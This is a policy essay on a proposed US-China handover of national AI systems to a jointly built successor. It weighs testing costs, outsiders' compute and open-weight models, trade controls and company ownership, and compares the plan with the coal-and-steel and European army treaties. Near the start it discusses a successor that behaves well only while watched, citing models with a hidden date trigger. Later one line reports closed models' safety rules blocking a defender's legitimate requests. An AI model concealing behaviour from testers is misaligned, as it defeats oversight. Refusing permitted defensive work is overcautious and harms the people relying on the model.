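A government that hurries may hand hospitals, power grids and eventually weapons to a system that nobody has had time to test. Longer tasks take longer to check. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one task in 1,000, testers need to see it complete about 3,000 typical tasks without failing. If each task takes an expert a working week to check, that is about 120,000 hours, or five weeks' work for 600 people.

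Governments could manage to test the successor once, but they would have to repeat the tests for each major update. If its builders released a new version every month, the testers would never finish. One answer is to keep the tested version in service until the next one passes, even when the newer version looks better.

More testing would not expose a successor that behaved well only while people were watching. Anthropic's models with the hidden date trigger could have passed 3,000 tests dated 2023 without revealing what they would do in 2024. Finding such a fault probably requires better ways to examine a model's inner workings, and no one can reliably predict when researchers will develop them.

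## What about states and companies outside the deal?

While the United States and China freeze their models and test a joint successor, other states and companies can keep developing theirs. These outsiders hardly matter at first because the two powers are so far ahead, but each cut narrows that lead.

Nuclear arms control has already faced the problem of countries outside a deal. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. China, with about 600 warheads in 2025, refused to join talks on a replacement because its arsenal was so much smaller. If the United States and Russia had cut to 500 each, China would have become the largest nuclear power. The INF Treaty did not bind China either, and China built a large force of land-based missiles in the range it banned. When the United States left the treaty in 2019, its main complaint was a Russian missile, but American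 officials also cited China's missiles.

The same thing could happen with chips. Suppose countries A and B hand over their chips one step a year under the common ceiling from the earlier example. Country C, which is outside the deal, starts with 100,000 chips and adds 50% each year.

| After | A's own chips | B's own chips | Successor's chips | C's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
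| Year 1 | 750,000 | 400,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Year 2 | 500,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 225,000 |
| Year 3 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 900,000 | 337,500 |
| Year 4 | 0 | 0 | 1,400,000 | 506,250 |

C starts with a tenth of A's chips and has more than A by the third year. The successor still has over two and a half times as many chips as C, so A and B are safe if it can defend them both.

C grows slowly in this example. Global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If C grew at that rate, it would have about 1.1 million chips after two years, more than twice as many as the successor. A and B would then have to keep buying chips for the successor or stop C from buying them.

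### Who has the compute

Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of the world's new AI compute and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). The report also gives China 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful models.

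Estimates of China's total AI computing power vary widely. In October 2026 Aqib Zakaria, a co-host of the ChinaTalk podcast episode *The Lithography Lever*, put it at about a million H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips, against more than 30 million in the United States. He added that Chinese companies could rent almost another million in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, estimates 4.6 million. Much of the difference is probably because the institute also counts smuggled chips and legal imports.

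The rented chips are a problem for a two-country treaty because inspectors would have no right to visit them. They make up a little over a fifth of the institute's total, and ChinaTalk puts the share supplied by foreign cloud companies at two-fifths.

Other countries are far behind the United States and China in AI computing power. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares, according to Epoch AI. Some smaller countries have imported many chips for their size. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* names Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and describes Southeast Asia as a hub for smuggling.

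Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 China will have about 15% of global compute, Europe 5%, and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%. The outsiders, Europe and the rest of the world, would together have slightly more than China, and they might cooperate. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of "bridge powers" share the first phase of training and bet on methods that need less compute, to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it.

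### How far free models trail the best

A country without its own laboratory can become a rival by downloading a model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in May that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was eight points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measures give different gaps. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers only cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. The last column converts each lag into task length, assuming that frontier task length doubles every four months.

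| Measure | Lag | Task length compared with the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, since January 2026 | 4 months | 50% |
| Epoch AI's furniture assembly test of visual reasoning | About 7 months | 30% |
| Barry's cybersecurity comparison | 6 to 7 months | 30% to 35% |
| Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 | 93 days | 59% |
| Raschka, for Amazon Ergo in December 2026 | 177 days | 37% |

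The lag between the best models and free ones limits how weak a national system can safely become. A national model that protects a hospital network has to stay ahead of any model a criminal gang can download until the successor takes over that job. If A stopped improving its best model in January and free models kept improving at their current pace, they would match it by May, or by July or August in cybersecurity.

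The true margin may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an online essay, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warns that some companies hosting open models run them badly, which would make the gap look too large. The largest open models, such as Kimi K3 (a Chinese model released in July 2026), are also too big to run on an ordinary computer, so limits on chips would still restrict how many copies an attacker could use.

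A handover might also slow the followers down. Nearly all the largest and best open-weight models are Chinese, according to the analyst firm RedMonk, as reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, so Beijing could stop most new releases of such models as part of the deal. The Institute for Progress credits much of China's success in narrowing the gap to distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers. If the strongest models stopped improving, developers who rely on distillation would have less to learn from, though nobody knows how much this would slow them.

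### Models that nobody can recall

Stopping new releases would not remove the models already on computers around the world. Governments could order cloud companies to stop offering them, but law-abiding users would lose access while criminals kept their copies.

Even that order would be unpopular. Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. When the White House hinted that month at banning Chinese models or imposing sanctions, 235 companies signed a letter against restricting open models. Defenders use these models too. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company tried leading closed models first, but their safety rules blocked its requests, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model.

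Outsiders can also improve a published model with further training. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by two leaders of MIRI, would limit such training to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for a full run. Like MIRI's later draft, it would leave 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would reach the limit in about six months, so a patient outsider could break it without owning a data centre.

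The parties should therefore assume that any attacker will have at least the best published model, with some further training. The successor has to be able to defend against such an attacker before any country switches off its national defences.

### Trade limits and their record

States have used trade to pressure outsiders before. Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members in 1990, and later stopped exporting the chemicals to them. They also stopped buying non-members' refrigerators and other products that contained the chemicals. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the same limits. Taiwan, which could not join because it is not in the United Nations, kept to the limits anyway to protect its exports.

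The protocol also offered rewards. Developing countries got ten extra years to make their cuts, and in 1990 the members created a fund to help them pay. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The effect of the trade limits is hard to separate from that of the money. The protocol also had an easier task, because manufacturers soon had substitutes to sell.

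Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention stopped trading a class of weapon ingredients with non-members in 2000. The prospect of losing sales helped persuade American chemical companies to support ratification in 1997. The convention now has 193 members, but trade pressure worked poorly on governments that cared more about weapons than exports. North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan never signed, and Israel signed without ratifying. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, and international investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons again.

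Nuclear export controls have delayed more programmes than they have stopped. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the test led supplier countries to coordinate their controls. Pakistan still built centrifuges, using designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands. His network then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even so, there are nine nuclear powers today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 there might be in the 1970s.

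That is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, because the other powers can deter a newcomer. *If Anyone Builds It* would allow no exceptions for superintelligence, which it compares to a mass thermonuclear war.

Chips are easier to control than uranium because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the leading AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main alternative supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But controls tend to push buyers towards the remaining gaps. In November 2026 the United States required licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and capped how much compute Chinese companies could rent. ChinaTalk pointed out that these companies might rent in Virginia instead.

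A handover would require Washington and Beijing to enforce, against other countries, the kind of restrictions that Washington now imposes on Beijing. China would probably demand an end to the American restrictions first, which would remove the main barrier to its own chip supply before it had given anything up. The two governments could instead lift the restrictions in batches, one for each step China takes.

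### Giving outsiders a reason to join

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes putting pressure on countries that stay out and rewarding those that join. Members would control exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them. They could also impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, disrupt a dangerous project. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. MIRI's researchers expect nearly all states to follow if the United States and China lead.

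The earlier draft is stricter. Only members could own or operate the chips the treaty covers, and each member would have to help, or at least not obstruct, measures against projects in non-member states.

Plan A relies more on sharing. Other countries could become observers and receive part of the economic gains. Observers can see whether the two leaders are cheating, which matters to a country that might otherwise start its own project out of fear. But they can't block decisions, so a government that wants influence may see little value in the role.

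*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combines the two approaches in principle, by sharing income and technology while limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. Sharing technology can go wrong, as it did with the Indian reactor, because what Canada shared was also what India needed for a bomb. Sharing access to a running model is safer than sharing chips or weights. A country could use the successor over a network for medicine and science, and lose access if it built a forbidden system.

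The drawback is that outside governments would depend on the members. A government that fears losing access during a dispute has a reason to build its own AI, which the offer is meant to prevent. The members could ease this fear by promising to withdraw service only after a neutral panel finds a violation, and never to cut off hospitals.

### Companies that own the systems

Private companies inside the two countries are a separate problem, because a president who signs a handover doesn't own the systems. Developers own the weights, employ the researchers and answer to investors, but most frontier developers use chips that belong to someone else. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government might therefore need the weights from one company and the chips from another that has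 promised them to thousands of customers.

Licensing does not change who owns a model. A law could forbid anyone to train or run a model above a certain capability without a licence, and make inspection and later deletion of the weights conditions of the licence. The United States went further with nuclear technology in 1946, when Congress banned private ownership of weapons-usable material. In 1954, Congress began letting companies run reactors under licence.

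An American AI licence would probably need a new law, because the Supreme Court has become unwilling to let agencies claim sweeping powers under old laws. Companies would also sue. The Court ruled in 1984, in a case about Monsanto, that trade secrets can count as property under the Constitution. An order to delete valuable model weights could therefore oblige the government to pay for them.

China could act faster. Its regulators already require many AI services to register before the public can use them, and the state supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, partly through a fund of about $8 billion.

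A government could buy a developer outright. The United States took about 61% of General Motors during its 2009 bankruptcy, but the company was nearly worthless then. RedMonk puts the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so buying both would cost about two years of American defence spending. The government could pay less for the frontier weights alone, but investors value the companies largely for their future models.

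Buying an AI company would not bind its researchers. They can resign, and in California their employers generally can't stop them from joining a competitor. China has a cheaper way to gain influence over a company. State funds take about 1% of one of its subsidiaries along with a board seat, which gives officials a say in decisions.

Compulsory transfer is the fastest route and the hardest to defend in an American court. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. The Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The rest of the act lets the president give government orders priority and direct scarce materials, which might secure chips more easily than weights. Congress could authorise a seizure with compensation, but passing the law would give companies months of warning,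 and a weights file is easy to copy abroad.

Chinese law allows the state to requisition private property in an emergency, and few companies would challenge a requisition in court. Beijing would have more trouble proving that no copy of the model remained. If a company gave up its model readily, American negotiators might suspect that it had kept a copy on official orders. Founders can also leave the country, as when the AI company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025.

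Contracting may be the best way to bring in people, because it gives them a reason to join. The governments would pay companies to help build and run the successor. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built and operated the American plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. DuPont had no rival product to give up, but an AI company would also need to agree not to train its own frontier models, and licences would have to impose the same limit on its competitors.

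American export law would also obstruct a joint contract, because showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen can count as an export even inside the United States. Engineers from the two countries couldn't share some of their work without licences or new legislation. China restricts exports of some algorithms too. Competing American companies would need protection from antitrust law if they agreed to stop developing models.

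A workable package would first license every large developer, then contract with those willing to build the successor, and reserve seizure with compensation for a company that refuses. The licence has to cover all of them on the same day, because if it covered only the three leading companies, the fourth could hire their staff.

### Start with two, or wait for more?

Starting with only two countries is quicker. MIRI's draft limits its first council to the United States and China so that the council can change its rules easily. The council can later add countries with significant power or leverage over AI. The earlier draft gave one vote each to 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most decisions needed a simple majority, so the other 13 could have outvoted the United States and China together. Neither government is likely to give up its AI under that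 rule.

A few other countries matter from the beginning because the chip controls depend on them. Taiwan makes the chips, the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for producing them, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Beijing claims Taiwan and would object to its signing as a state. One model is the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China.

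Waiting for everyone to join would take years, and every late signatory could demand concessions. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by taking effect once 11 countries had ratified it, as long as they accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The same threshold would be too low for AI, because the United States alone has more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute. The United States and China together have about 82%, so a 90% threshold would also require signatories with almost half of the rest.

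The deal could require more members as the stakes rise. Inspections and a freeze on new national models could begin with just the two leading states and the chip-making countries, since both leaders could reverse these steps. The deal would need more members before the leaders' holdings fell close to the largest outsider's, and almost every country with a large data centre would need to join before anyone deleted weights.

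The parties could also make each cut conditional on outsiders' systems staying below a set capability level. This would protect the parties, but a fixed level would soon be out of date. If they chose the level of today's best models and developers kept releasing open-weight models, those models would reach it in about four months, probably before a treaty took effect.

The condition could also be abused. A party that wanted to delay its next cut might quietly help a friendly outsider exceed the limit. Outsiders would gain a veto over the process, which they could use to extract money or technology. Finke's four-month withdrawal clause has the same weakness, because an outsider's data centre could give a member grounds to leave.

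It would be better to require the successor, before each cut, to defend both countries' networks against the best open-weight model and the strongest attack that inspectors think a non-party could mount. If it failed, the parties would give it more chips or work on its defences instead of waiting for other countries to slow down. Chips that a party's companies rent abroad would count towards that party's ceiling, so neither government could hide its national system in a country that had not signed.

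## Why did Western Europe pool its coal and steel but not its armies?

The members of any handover would have to give up AI systems they already run and depend on a joint one. In the early 1950s, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg twice agreed to share control of something vital. One treaty put their coal and steel industries under common rules and lasted fifty years. They also signed a treaty to merge their armies, but it never took effect.

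### Coal and steel

On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting all French and German coal and steel production under one High Authority, in an organisation that other European countries could join. Armies needed both materials, and Schuman argued that pooling them would change the future of regions that had long made munitions. "Europe will not be made all at once, or according to a single plan", he said in the statement, which the European Union publishes as *Schuman declaration May 1950*.

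France and West Germany each gained something almost immediately. French steel mills needed coal and coke from the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and the pooling plan gave French buyers the same right to them as German buyers. France also expected the Americans and British to lift their controls on German industry soon, which would have left France with no say over the Ruhr.

West Germany exchanged controls that applied only to Germans for rules that applied to all six countries. Since 1949 an international authority had decided how much Ruhr coal Germany must export, and the occupying powers had limited German steel output to 11.1 million tonnes a year. The occupying powers agreed to end these controls once the new Community was working. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer accepted Schuman's plan on the day of the announcement.

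The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), reproduced by CVCE, gave the High Authority nine members. The governments chose eight together, and those eight elected the ninth. No country could have more than two members, so the French and Germans together could never form a majority. Members could not take instructions from any government or hold a financial interest in coal or steel. They decided by majority vote, and their decisions were binding.

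The High Authority had less control over production than Schuman's announcement implied. The treaty banned tariffs, quotas and subsidies on coal and steel among the six countries, and the High Authority's main job was to enforce fair competition. It could intervene directly in production only when absolutely necessary. Companies kept their mines and mills and went on competing.

### How the powers moved

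Governments gave up their powers over coal and steel one at a time. Under the *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions*, an agreement attached to the treaty, governments kept each power until the High Authority announced that it was ready to take over that power. They had to report their subsidies immediately but could keep paying them until the common market opened.

The coal market could not open until payments to weak mines had begun. The convention allowed six months for this, with more time if the member governments agreed, and the steel market was due to open two months after coal. The coal market opened in February 1953 and the steel market in May. According to the encyclopedia entry *European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC)*, special measures then continued for five years because Belgium and Italy had insisted on time to adapt.

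Belgium needed the most help because its coal came from thin seams and cost much more to mine than German coal. During the transition, German and Dutch producers paid a levy to support the weak mines, most of which were Belgian. The levy was capped at 1.5% of their coal revenue in the first year, and the cap fell by 0.3 percentage points a year. This resembles the staged compensation that country A needed in the earlier example of unequal chip stocks. Compensation was easier to arrange for coal because the Belgians' potential losses were financial, so money could make up for them.

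### The European army

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. The United States worried about a similar attack in Europe and pressed its allies to let West Germany raise troops. Many French people could not accept a German army so soon after the Second World War. On 24 October the prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would include German soldiers. According to Wiener Zeitung's *Das lange Scheitern der Euro-Armee* (2022), he did not want Germans to control the higher command or the supply organisation. The negotiators later had to revise terms that discriminated against Germany.

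The six countries signed the treaty for a European Defence Community (EDC) on 27 May 1952. It bans national armed forces but lets states keep police, a guard for the head of state, and forces for their colonies, for Berlin and Austria, and for United Nations missions (English translation in the US Senate's *Treaty Constituting the European Defense Community*, 1952).

The other troops would wear one uniform and answer to a nine-member Commissariat modelled on the High Authority. Each infantry unit of about 13,000 soldiers would come from a single country. Army corps would combine units from several countries and provide much of their supply and maintenance, so a national unit would have had trouble fighting alone for long. In wartime the whole force would serve under NATO's supreme commander, who has always been an American.

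The members would also have shared a military budget, and companies would have needed the Commissariat's permission to make weapons. The total budget and each country's contribution would have required a unanimous vote, so France would have kept a veto over both.

| | Coal and steel | Armies |
|---|---|---|
| What countries kept | Their companies, mines and mills | Police, and forces for colonies and some missions abroad |
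| What they gave up | The right to use tariffs, quotas and subsidies | Most of their troops, and control over arms production |
| When authority moved | One power at a time, once the High Authority was ready | On the first day for existing units in the first wave |
| Time allowed to adapt | A preparatory period, then five years | Up to 18 months to form the forces, unless all agreed to more |
| Time from signing to the French vote | 8 months | 27 months |

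Under the defence plan, units would join the mixed commands only when both were ready, and the build-up was not supposed to weaken either the European or the national forces. But each government would have lost legal authority over its existing units before the joint army had shown that it could work.

### The vote of August 1954

The treaty needed approval from every signatory. West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg had all ratified it by April 1954. In Italy, parliamentary committees voted in favour, but the full chamber never voted, according to Il Foglio's *Una proposta creativa per la difesa comune europea* (2026).

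Successive French governments put off the vote because they were unsure of winning. In August 1954 Prime Minister Pierre Mendès-France asked the other five countries to suspend the treaty's supranational powers for eight years and to mix only the troops stationed nearest the Soviet bloc. They refused. He then brought the treaty to the National Assembly without staking his government on the result.

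On 30 August the Assembly voted 319 to 264, with 12 abstentions, for a motion to reject the treaty, according to Infobae's *El acuerdo entre los ‘padres de Europa’ de hace 70 años* (2026). Fabbrini (2026) argues that France technically postponed the treaty rather than rejecting it, because the motion was procedural.

Within two months the governments agreed on a replacement. West Germany would have its own army within NATO, under NATO command. West Germany and Italy also joined an existing defence pact between Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which became the Western European Union. It set ceilings on its members' forces in continental Europe and created an agency to check their armaments.

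West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent. The French Assembly narrowly approved these terms in December 1954, and West Germany joined NATO the following May. France had proposed the European army to prevent a German one, but it accepted a German army four months after voting down its own proposal.

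### Was an army too close to sovereignty?

Armies are more central to a state's power than coal mines are. A government that can't subsidise its steel mills can still defend its borders, but one without an army depends on others to do so. Under the European Defence Community (EDC), France would have needed the Commissariat's cooperation and the consent of NATO's supreme commander to withdraw some of its troops from the European force for an emergency in its colonies.

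Yet four countries agreed to merge their armies. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg could not have stopped a Soviet invasion alone, so they would have given up less real independence by merging their forces. The explanation therefore works better for France, which still fought its own wars, than for the group as a whole. Later history partly supports it, since the European Union has created a common currency but still has no common army.

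### Who had more to lose?

France already had an army and an empire, while West Germany had no army and was still under occupation. The defence treaty would have given West Germany soldiers, and it was linked to another agreement that would have ended most of the occupation. Until the first forces were ready, the treaty's voting formula would have given West Germany three points, the same as France.

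The permanent formula could have hurt France further. It based a country's voting weight on the average of its share of the money and its share of the troops. Negotiators had planned a force of 43 divisions, of which 14 (33%) were French and 12 (28%) German, according to *ПАРИЖСКИЙ ДОГОВОР 1952* on the Russian educational site history.ru. If France had sent four of its divisions to a colonial war, its share of the divisions would have fallen to 26% and Germany's would have risen to 31%. This was a realistic worry because France was fighting in Indochina until July 1954.

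Unequal sacrifice explains the difference between the two treaties well, since France and Germany both gained quickly from pooling coal and steel. It doesn't explain why France, after rejecting the defence treaty, soon accepted a German army under weaker European control. The French may have cared more about keeping their own army than about preventing a German one, but the new agreement also came with a British promise of troops.

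### Did Britain's absence decide it?

Britain stayed out of the defence plan, which made France more afraid that Germany would dominate the group, according to Finabel (2026), a European army research organisation. Britain also stayed out of the coal and steel treaty, so this alone cannot explain the different results. Its absence probably mattered more for armies, because France wanted British soldiers beside its own if Germany became strong again.

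CVCE's *The draft EDC Treaty (1952)* lists an April 1954 agreement in which Britain promised to cooperate with the European Defence Community, but this did not win over enough French deputies. That autumn Britain made a firmer troop commitment as part of a plan the deputies did accept. That plan also let France keep its army, so the British commitment can't fully explain why they accepted it.

### Did the danger pass, and did delay matter?

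The Korean War had created the pressure for a European army. After Stalin died in March 1953 and the Korean armistice followed in July, a Soviet attack on Western Europe seemed less likely. But even after the armistice, the Belgian and Luxembourg parliaments approved the treaty to create the army. The calmer mood may have made it easier for French deputies to reject the treaty, but in December 1954 they approved German rearmament under another agreement, without any new crisis.

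The long delay gave opponents time to organise, and France had four prime ministers between the signing and the vote. But governments delayed partly because the treaty was already unpopular, so an early vote might also have failed.

A campaign to revive the treaty provides another test. Fabbrini (2024) argued in *European Defense Integration after Trump’s Re-Election* that the treaty could still take effect if France and Italy ratified it. Supporters formed a project called ALCIDE, and a member of the Italian parliament introduced a ratification bill in April 2025. By June 2026 both Italian chambers had such bills, according to the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2026). In September Manfred Weber, who leads the largest party in the European Parliament, called for reviving the idea. He wanted European forces so closely connected that no later government could separate them, according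 to Adnkronos' *Weber rispolvera la “Ced*.

The law professor Robert Schütze disagrees, arguing in Verfassungsblog's *Again, the European Defence Community Is Dead, Let It Rest in Peace* (2026) that late ratification faces obstacles in international and European law, and that reviving an organisation led by NATO is unwise. His second point is awkward for the campaign, which began because Europeans doubted American protection but would use a treaty that puts an American general in command.

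Neither France nor Italy had ratified the treaty by October 2026, when Pina Picierno, a vice-president of the European Parliament, was still suggesting that the Italian government take it up, according to Adnkronos' *Ue, Picierno (Sp): "Su difesa riparta da De Gasperi"*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about the United States have revived interest in a European army, but they have not been enough to create one.

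### Ideas and party politics

The French Assembly elected in June 1951 approved the coal and steel treaty that December but rejected the army treaty in 1954. The Gaullists (followers of Charles de Gaulle) and the communists opposed both treaties. The difference in 1954 came from the parties between them, especially the Socialists, who split almost evenly over the army. Finabel considers the growing strength of the Gaullists and communists in the Assembly decisive, but no election took place between the two votes.

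In *A Certain Idea of Europe* (2003), the political scientist Craig Parsons argues that French politicians' ideas about Europe divided them within their own parties, so neither economic interests nor party loyalty can explain their positions. Some wanted supranational institutions, others cooperation between governments, and others traditional alliances. The outcome depended on who held office, often for reasons unrelated to Europe. Schuman launched the coal and steel plan after consulting only a few colleagues. Mendès-France had come to power mainly to end the war in Indochina and felt little commitment to the European Defence Community.

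The Socialist split is strong evidence for Parsons's argument, because members of the same party faced similar pressures and reached opposite conclusions. But the Socialists had largely supported the coal and steel treaty, so what was being pooled also mattered. Ideas can explain which Socialists opposed a common army better than they explain why so many more objected to sharing soldiers than to sharing coal.

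The motion would have failed if 28 deputies had switched sides in August 1954, although the treaty would still have needed a final vote. The result is therefore weak evidence that merging armies was impossible, but stronger evidence that France would find a merger hard to accept, because France had proposed the plan and could not approve it after four years of debate.

### Did the coal and steel Community work?

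Pooling coal and steel may also have been less successful than it looks. In *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe* (1991), the historian John Gillingham argues that the High Authority failed to reshape the industries as its founders intended. German coal producers, for example, kept selling much of their output jointly despite the Authority's efforts to break up their cartel. He sees the Community's main achievement as diplomatic, because it settled much of the quarrel between France and Germany without a peace treaty.

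*The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) argues that governments often ignored the Community when its rules were inconvenient. After demand for coal collapsed in the late 1950s, the High Authority asked the member governments in 1959 for emergency powers to limit production, and they refused. Many Belgian mines closed in the following years despite the earlier payments.

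The Community had some power. During a steel crisis in 1980, its member governments approved compulsory production quotas, and its institutions became a model for today's European Union. But if Gillingham, Alter and Steinberg are right, it survived partly because its members could avoid the most painful obligations, so it is a poor guide to an AI agreement in which one evasion could be disastrous.

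### Shared rules or a shared replacement

The coal and steel treaty pooled regulation but left the companies in those industries separate. The defence treaty would have replaced most national forces with a joint one. A handover would similarly replace national AI systems with a jointly built one.

The coal and steel precedent supports a joint regulator for national AI systems. American and Chinese companies would keep their models, and the regulator would inspect data centres, license large training runs and penalise violations. Of the published plans, this is closest to Plan A's shared ceiling on capability. The regulator could take over one power at a time, as the High Authority did. It might begin by collecting reports of large training runs, similar to the early reports on subsidies, and license the runs only after its inspectors had shown they could detect undeclared ones.

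The High Authority included six countries, so the smaller members could settle a dispute between France and Germany. A joint American and Chinese regulator would need neutral members to settle disputes, like the tripwire panel described earlier.

France and Germany also had a powerful ally, the United States, which protected them both and wanted them to cooperate, and Germany had recently lost a war. The United States and China have no such protector, so even shared regulation would be harder for them than it was for the Europeans.

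The defence plan is a warning about a full handover, but some of its difficulties might be smaller for AI. The United States and China both have advanced systems to give up, whereas Germany had no army to give up in 1952. Both would keep their conventional and nuclear forces. The parties could also leave each task under national authority until the successor had proved it could do that task, whereas the EDC would have taken legal control of existing units on its first day.

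The euro shows that European governments can replace an important national system with a joint one. Eleven countries fixed their exchange rates in January 1999 after meeting tests on inflation, debt and interest rates, and in 2002 new notes and coins replaced the national ones. Germany gave up the Deutschmark, one of the most trusted currencies, so even a country with more to lose than its partners will sometimes join. But a country that regrets joining the euro can create a new currency, at great cost, without fearing that a neighbour has secretly kept a better one.
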